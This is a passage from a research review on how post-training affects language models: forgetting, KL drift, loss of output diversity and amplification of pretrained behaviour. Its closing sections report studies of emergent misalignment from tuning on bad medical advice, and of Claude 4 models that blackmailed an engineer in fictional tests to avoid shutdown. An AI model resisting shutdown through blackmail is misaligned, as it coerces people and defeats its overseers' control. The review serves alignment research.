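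*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general knowledge, SFT raised accuracy on that task by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

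Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused severe forgetting even when it used the starting model's own correct answers ("Self-SFT"), but generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it. DPO on a fixed set of the starting model's answers, like Self-SFT, never updates its data, so it may drift more than DPO that regularly collects new pairs. However, they did not test a preference loss.

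Forgetting in these experiments depended mainly on who wrote the answers, which hardly affected the effective rank of the update in the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier. Effective rank depended instead on whether the average reward was subtracted. It is therefore unlikely to be the main link between the data and forgetting, although the two sets of experiments used different models and tasks. Overlap with the leading pretrained directions could still be that link.

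### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

The KL divergences so far compare the tuned model with the base model. Other work compares it with the distribution it is trained to match. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(target ‖ tuned), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ target). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the practical difference is whether the samples come from the target or from the model being trained.

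Chen and colleagues found that whether SFT's forward KL objective preserves more old behaviour than reverse KL depends on the starting model. One might expect it to preserve more because forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing any answer in the target. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, learning the new task removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one free to move towards the new task, the loss was 0.12 under forward KL and almost zero under reverse KL. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was far away.

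Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove related results for a model that mixes an old and a new component. They distinguish losing the old component's share of the probability from distorting the component itself. If the two components do not overlap, and β is the old component's share, the loss for SFT on new data alone is

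log(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new target ‖ new component)

This loss is lowest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model represents it perfectly. If old examples make up 30% of the training data, the best β is 0.3. Under reverse KL, the old component keeps its share, and the pull on an already correct old component shrinks exponentially as the two components move apart.

But the comparison gives reverse KL an advantage, because its target includes the old behaviour and the SFT target does not. The target in RLHF and DPO includes the reference model, so the result may apply to them. GRPO without a KL penalty has no such target, yet it caused little forgetting in the experiments above, so the theory does not explain those runs. The theory also does not model separate prompts, so it describes the loss of old answers rather than damage to unrelated abilities through shared weights.

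### When KL on the new task misleads

On-target KL cannot always predict forgetting. In the earlier two-direction model, two updates both had an on-target KL of 0.5, but their off-target KLs were 0.5 and 0.005. The law can hold only where larger changes on the new task tend to come with larger changes elsewhere.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection for models that learn several tasks in sequence. KL on the current task, they argue, protects earlier tasks only when the inputs are similar enough. They prove a bound that uses the earlier task's own prompts:

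change in average reward ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token, measured along answers from the old model. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, answers have up to 500 tokens and D is 0.00004, average reward can fall by at most 0.1. At a D of 0.004, the limit is 1, the full reward range, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The bound guarantees a limit on the loss when drift is small, but it doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

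Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B, a model that handles text and images, on five tasks in sequence. The table gives average accuracy in percent, measured for each task right after training on it and again after training on all five.

| Training | Right after each task | After all five | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
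| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, the paper's method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning caused some forgetting, but less than SFT. Here the usual KL penalty cut forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points with little reduction in learning, although the paper concludes that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting. In the 2B model, the penalty cut forgetting from 11.6 to 6.5 points, but the model learned much less and finished with lower accuracy.

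CPO is GSPO with an added penalty for changing the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. It had lower KL on earlier tasks than GSPO, as the bound would suggest. When Luo and colleagues protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, final accuracy was only 56.2%, although the model learned the tasks almost equally well. So which weights an update changes can affect forgetting even when the model learns about equally well. But they did not compare the protected weights with the leading pretrained directions, or report whether on-target KL was equal.

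Direct tests of the law in other settings gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(base ‖ tuned) and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. The table lists some of their measurements, with the KL followed by the average percentage-point drop on other tasks.

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
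| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO always had the lowest KL and forgot least. But in four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT, including the last three rows here, the run with more KL forgot less. Pooling models and tasks also weakens the correlation. For example, one run with a KL of 3.0 dropped 14.0 points, while another with a KL of 52.4 dropped only 6.9. KL is thus good at distinguishing methods that differ greatly in drift, such as GRPO and SFT, but less reliable for ranking methods that drift by similar amounts.

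*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. KL and forgetting had correlations of 0.22 to 0.54 for synthetic news, while three of the four correlations for biomedical documents were negative. Each correlation comes from only six models and would have to exceed about 0.8 to stand out clearly from chance, so these results neither support nor refute the law.

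The choice of base model matters because KL from the post-trained model counts a return towards the pretrained model as drift, even when it recovers a lost skill. In the same paper, fine-tuning mostly damaged skills gained in post-training, such as following instructions, and tended to move models back towards their pretrained versions. For Qwen3 8B, tuning on the news articles even raised a reasoning score from 47% to 54%, closer to the pretrained model's 57%.

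### KL in preference-tuned models

Most studies that measure KL in preference-tuned models compare it with reward on the tuning task and don't measure forgetting. They show which methods achieve a given reward gain with less KL on that task.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared preference tuning on newly generated answers (online) with tuning on a fixed dataset (offline). At the same KL, online tuning generally performed better, and the gap remained with a loss that relied less on contrasting answers. On one chat dataset, however, there was little difference between the two.

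But offline training does not always cause more drift. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL in a sentiment task, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO trains on the model's current answers, which alone should have given it an advantage, but its optimisation may have been less efficient.

Among methods that use fresh answers, the choice of loss often matters little. In a summarisation task with Pythia 410M, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports a drift score of 1.13 for both online DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. Their win rates were similar, at 85% and 82%. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found almost the same trade-off for its method and PPO on summarisation and dialogue.

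But training on bad answers can still help limit drift. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared RLOO, which trains on all of the model's samples, with RAFT, which trains only on the best ones. With a stronger KL penalty, RAFT achieved less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the source of the data cannot explain the difference.

The reference model also affects KL drift. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. On dialogue data, TR-DPO produced more KL than ordinary DPO. At the same KL, it performed worse than the paper's own method, which adjusts the penalty for each preference pair.

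Drift values from different studies are not directly comparable. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports a KL of 37.3 and a win rate of 52.6% for DPO, while the drift score given above for online DPO on the same kind of summarisation task is 1.13. The 1.13 comes from a column labelled "Perplexity/KL", so the two studies probably measured different things. Even when two figures are both KL, a total over a whole answer is much larger than an average per token.

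There is even less evidence comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, LoRA often forgot less but also learned less. The clearest comparison at similar levels of learning is Qwen2.5 3B on the news articles, where LoRA scored 45.0% on the new facts and full fine-tuning scored 44.6%. LoRA kept maths accuracy at 36.3%, close to the original 37.2%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 23.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical documents, the gains were also similar, but LoRA had no advantage in maths or code. All methods shared a learning rate for each model, so neither comparison shows each method at its best. The paper does not give separate KL values for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and neither method used a preference loss here.

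### Separating the effects of geometry and data

The geometry of an update could affect forgetting through on-target KL, if some directions achieve the same preference gain while changing the answers less. It could also affect forgetting independently of on-target KL, if two updates with the same gain and the same on-target KL have different effects on other prompts. Or the data could determine both geometry and forgetting, if fresh answers produce off-principal updates and separately reduce forgetting.

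A DPO experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying the data and the directions independently. Half the runs would use response pairs sampled from the current model throughout training, and half would use fixed pairs from other models. All runs would use the same prompts, the same reward model for labelling, and pairs with similar reward gaps. Within each half, the fixed-subspace adapters described earlier would confine the update to different directions in different runs. Unrestricted runs would show which directions the update tends to take with each kind of data.

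The researchers would repeat each combination with several learning rates and values of β, then compare runs with the same held-out preference accuracy. They would measure KL in both directions on the tuning prompts and on a broad set of other prompts. They would also test abilities the model had before preference tuning.

If the choice of directions changes forgetting only when it also changes on-target KL, the directions affect forgetting through that KL. If runs with equal preference accuracy and equal on-target KL still forget different amounts depending on their directions, the directions have an effect that the KL-forgetting law does not capture. If forgetting depends on the source of the preference pairs but hardly on the assigned directions, the off-principal updates are a by-product of the data.

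## How tuning amplifies behaviour the base model already has

A tuned model can behave very differently from its base model while giving only answers that the base model might also have given. If the base model uses bullet points in half its answers, tuning can make it use them in almost all of them. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows that such a shift requires little KL divergence from the base model.

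### The exact optimum

Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

1. Add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. This gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
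2. Rearrange to get log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer.
3. Take exponentials and choose c so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The result is the closed-form solution behind DPO:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all answers. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and notes that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

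At the optimum, the odds between two answers are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an answer the base model never gives still has zero probability.

Suppose the base model uses two styles equally often, one style earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. Tuning raises the odds of the higher-reward style from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the split becomes 88% to 12%. The KL from the base model is only about 0.33 nats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that people choose the higher-reward style just 55% of the time, yet the tuned model uses it 88% of the time.

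| Share of the preferred style before | Reward gap | β | Share after | KL(tuned ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.1 | 88% | 3.7 |

Raising a rare style to 88% takes about eleven times as much KL as raising a common one. A KL penalty therefore favours behaviour that the base model already shows often. The penalty also does little to preserve variety. Eliminating one of two equally common styles takes at most 0.69 nats, so a model with low KL drift may still have lost one of them.

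*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies instead of single answers and calculates when one takes over. For a strategy's share to grow from ν to 1 − ε, the reward gap divided by β must be at least log[(1 − ν)(1 − ε)/(νε)]. Growing from 50% to 99% requires a ratio of 4.6, or a reward gap of 0.46 when β is 0.1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average reward. Without the KL term, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1.2 and 1 would then appear about 55% and 45% of the time.

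Real training may lose more variety than the closed form implies. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a small β, the optimum is close to the distribution described earlier, the base model's with the wrong answers removed, so it keeps every correct answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent that distribution. Training then tends towards policies that the network can represent but that give only a few valid answers. The KL term is meant to prevent forgetting, but it can't prevent this loss of variety when β is small.

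### One format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested amplification in models whose pretraining data they had chosen. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems. Each set has a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked the format of the answers.

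In almost every run, one format quickly displaced the others. In the 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets, this happened within the first pass through the questions, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. The format that displaced the others was not always the most common or the most accurate one.

| Model and problem sets | Before reinforcement learning | Winning format |
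|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B, all three sets | Ordinary language rarest, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

In the second row, the model settled on the worse format. It finished with lower accuracy than the model in the first row, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. In the third row, tuning amplified the rarest format, and the model ended up more accurate than the smaller model with the same pretraining data.

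The closed form explains part of this. A model that cannot predict which answers will be correct can still favour a format, so each format's average accuracy acts as its reward. If one format is five percentage points more accurate than the others, a KL coefficient of 0.01 raises its odds at the optimum by a factor of e⁵, about 150. A coefficient of 0.001 raises them by a factor of e⁵⁰, which leaves almost no probability for any other format. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with some answers in ordinary language remaining at 0.01 but not at 0.001.

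But if each format's accuracy stays fixed, the formula predicts the wrong winners in the second and third rows. Accuracy changes during training, and a format that improves quickly can overtake one that starts ahead. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data barely changed how often the model used that format, but it may have made the format easier to improve at first. If so, the base model's observable behaviour only partly predicts what tuning will amplify.

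At the lower KL coefficient, the loss of variety slightly reduced the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by the end of training. At the higher coefficient, that share stayed stable. Single-attempt accuracy improved by about the same amount at both coefficients, so the stronger penalty made tuning more conservative without reducing the gain.

Reinforcement learning also did more than select a format. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, the 1-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data included all three problem sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500 test. Because these experiments used checkable answers, they show how a reward can amplify pretrained behaviour but not which behaviour a preference dataset would amplify.

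### Diversity after preference tuning

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested how well it transferred to news articles. They measured the semantic diversity of its summaries by generating 16 per prompt, converting each to a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracting the average cosine similarity between the vectors from 1. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit data, 0.32 after ORPO (a preference method with no reference model) and 0.24 after DPO.

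Variety fell much further when the preferred answers were a larger model's news summaries and the rejected ones were the original summaries. Methods that trained directly on this fixed data, such as DPO, ended at 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO, which used a reward model trained on the same pairs. On news articles, GRPO had a win rate of 80% and DPO 79%, so GRPO kept about three times the variety for about the same gain.

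The very low values are not a clear case of amplification, because the smaller, tuned model had copied a template from the larger model and used it at roughly the same rate. About 10% of the tuned model's summaries followed the template, which begins "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the larger model's summaries and 0.2% of summaries from models trained on the Reddit data. The judge that compared the summaries did not penalise the template.

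*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by the same researchers, follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through each stage of its training. The Think version learns from long reasoning traces generated by two other models, and the Instruct version learns from a broader mix. The RL-Zero version goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

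| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. The cause is uncertain because the two versions used different preference pairs and Think had less diversity left to lose. In Think, SFT caused nearly all of the loss. Studies that compare a finished chat model with its pretrained version may therefore attribute earlier losses to preference tuning.

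RL-Zero's 93% and the *Echo Chamber* finding that reinforcement learning eliminated whole formats can both hold, because a model can lose variety on the kind of question used in training and keep it elsewhere. *Echo Chamber* measured formats on that kind of question. The 15 tasks in the RL-Zero result include summarisation and creative writing, which are far from the maths and code that most RL-Zero models trained on.

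Some of the loss of diversity comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the decline remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

Narrowing can also be hard to notice. On creative writing, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. It wrote similar stories in more varied language, and a judge preferred them to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

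### Which existing features a preference loss picks

In preference training, a model tends to learn fastest where its activations already separate the two kinds of example it is learning to tell apart. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) gave an early theory of this effect. Im and Li used DPO to teach Llama 2 7B various personas, such as agreeableness, training only the output layer. The model read a statement and answered whether it would say something like it. "Yes" was the preferred answer for 500 statements that fit the persona, and "No" for 500 that did not.

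Im and Li define a persona's preference distinguishability as the distance between μ₊ and μ₋, the average final hidden states for the two sets of statements. Under some conditions on how the hidden states vary, they prove that after t steps with learning rate η the output weights have, with high probability, moved by at most

6βηt · ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

If the two averages are nearly equal, the weights can move only slowly. This is an upper limit on speed, so it doesn't prove that the model learns distinguishable personas quickly. A second theorem supports that claim by giving a minimum rate at which the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards μ₊ − μ₋.

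The first training step shows why tuning amplifies existing behaviour. Each statement that fits a persona pushes the boundary along the statement's hidden state, and each one that doesn't fit pushes it the opposite way. The total push is therefore along μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. When several personas train together, the push is along the average of their differences. If two personas have differences (4, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5). Its dot product is 8 with the first difference and 0.5 with the second, so the first persona initially improves 16 times as fast, although its averages are only four times as far apart. If the second difference were (−1, 1), its dot product with the new average would be −1, and that persona would get worse at first.

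In the experiments, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas, including when two personas were trained together. But these experiments held the hidden states fixed, and full preference tuning can change them too. The theory also concerns directions in activations, not the singular vectors of the weights.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* shows which existing features tuning adjusts when the preference dataset is more typical. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. They froze two Gemma 2 models and used the SimPO loss to train an adapter that could only strengthen or weaken these features at one layer.

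The adapter relied mostly on features for style, such as lists, markdown and punctuation. In the smaller model, it lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Cancelling its changes to style features raised the loss to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, cancelling the style changes raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21, and cancelling the honesty, safety and ethics changes raised it to 2.67. Style may separate preferred from rejected answers more clearly, which would fit Im and Li's theory, but the paper did not measure distinguishability.

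The same experiment gives direct evidence on whether reuse is conservative, because the adapter could only reuse features the model already had. The table compares the adapter with ordinary SimPO training of all the weights.

| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 6.99 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, adapter | 2.58 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all weights | 2.19 | 4.4 |
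| Gemma 2 9B, before | 6.09 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapter | 2.46 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all weights | 2.74 | 77.8 |

In the 9B model, the adapter achieved a slightly better preference loss than full training but destroyed the model's measured ability in maths, which full training preserved. The paper suggests that the features needed for the preferences are entangled with those needed for maths. Few results compare the two methods on a preference loss at a similar gain, and this one favours the view that reusing pretrained directions amplifies changes.

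This evidence is still far from decisive. The adapter had to produce the whole effect at one layer, which may require an unusually large change there. The fully trained 9B model was a public release with its own training settings. A score of exactly zero may also partly reflect broken formatting. The researchers trained both versions of the 2B model themselves, and maths scores collapsed in both.

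### Why general misalignment is easier to learn

Supervised tuning provides a clearer case of a model adopting a broad existing behaviour rather than a narrow new one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

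The researchers obtained a model that misbehaved only in medicine by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original chat model, measured on questions from other domains. That model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains worked much less well, because by the time general misalignment disappeared, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

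The researchers compared the general and narrow solutions in three forms: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA.

- **Efficiency:** They rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller norm to do it.
- **Stability:** They mixed random noise into the trained parameters. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
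- **Reversion:** They removed the KL penalty from a narrow solution and continued training. It turned back into the general one.

The general solution was more conservative than the narrow one in weight distance, but it changed behaviour far more widely, and its KL from the chat model was about twice as high. Soligo and colleagues suggest that misalignment lies along a direction that is unusually effective at changing later computation. The higher KL is expected on general questions, because the penalty suppressed the narrow solution's KL outside medicine. The general solution's KL was also twice as high on medical questions, perhaps partly because it had learned the bad advice better.

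The general solution fits even purely medical data better, possibly because a narrow model must first recognise a question as medical, and rare failures to do so add heavily to the training loss. The researchers suggest this explanation in the discussion below the post, but it is still a hypothesis. For example, a general model that gives the trained answer a probability of 90% on every question has an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model that gives it 95% on most questions, but only 5% on the one in 20 it fails to recognise, has a slightly higher average probability but an average loss of 0.20.

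*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found a similar link between how closely a model fits its training data and how widely the behaviour spreads. Across 29 learning-rate schedules for one model and one domain, no run improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower, so changing the schedule was not enough to confine the behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues also found that behaviour can look confined when the general direction is present but too weak to show. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but scaling up their updates brought the misalignment back. Those models would have scored as conservative on a benchmark of off-target behaviour.

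### When alignment training stays narrow

Good behaviour often spreads less readily than this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This comes from an overview of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

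*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one such failure, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trace this to a gap in the safety training, which was mostly RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. That training had been enough for chat, but when the model had tools and a mission, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in stories. It also misbehaved more often when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

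The researchers then tried to close the gap, mainly with supervised training. The table gives the rate of misaligned actions for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three such tests.

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemma, AI also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
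| Same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, but it worked as well as 28 times as much data that looked like them. It also led to the best overall score on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The subject matter alone does not explain this, because the same kind of advice data left the rate at 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

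Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also generalised. In one experiment, it lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that such texts change what the model expects an AI to do in situations its safety training doesn't cover.

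In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the starting model affects how far training generalises. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could generalise to different values depending on the documents. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from associations the models had before fine-tuning.

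This helps explain why bad medical advice generalised to other contexts and good chat behaviour did not. Neither dataset covered those contexts, so the models' behaviour there depended on associations they already had. The chat model apparently linked bad advice to a general idea of misbehaviour, while Claude 4 only partly linked its conduct in chats to the conduct of an AI with tools. Training can override such associations if it covers the other contexts. Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty covered them, but the usual RLHF penalty does not.

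Soligo and colleagues produced the general behaviour with one steering vector and the narrow behaviour with another, both added at the same layer, so the number of directions cannot explain why the general behaviour spreads further. Neither vector changes with the question, so in the narrow case the later layers must make the vector produce bad advice on medical questions while leaving other answers almost unchanged.
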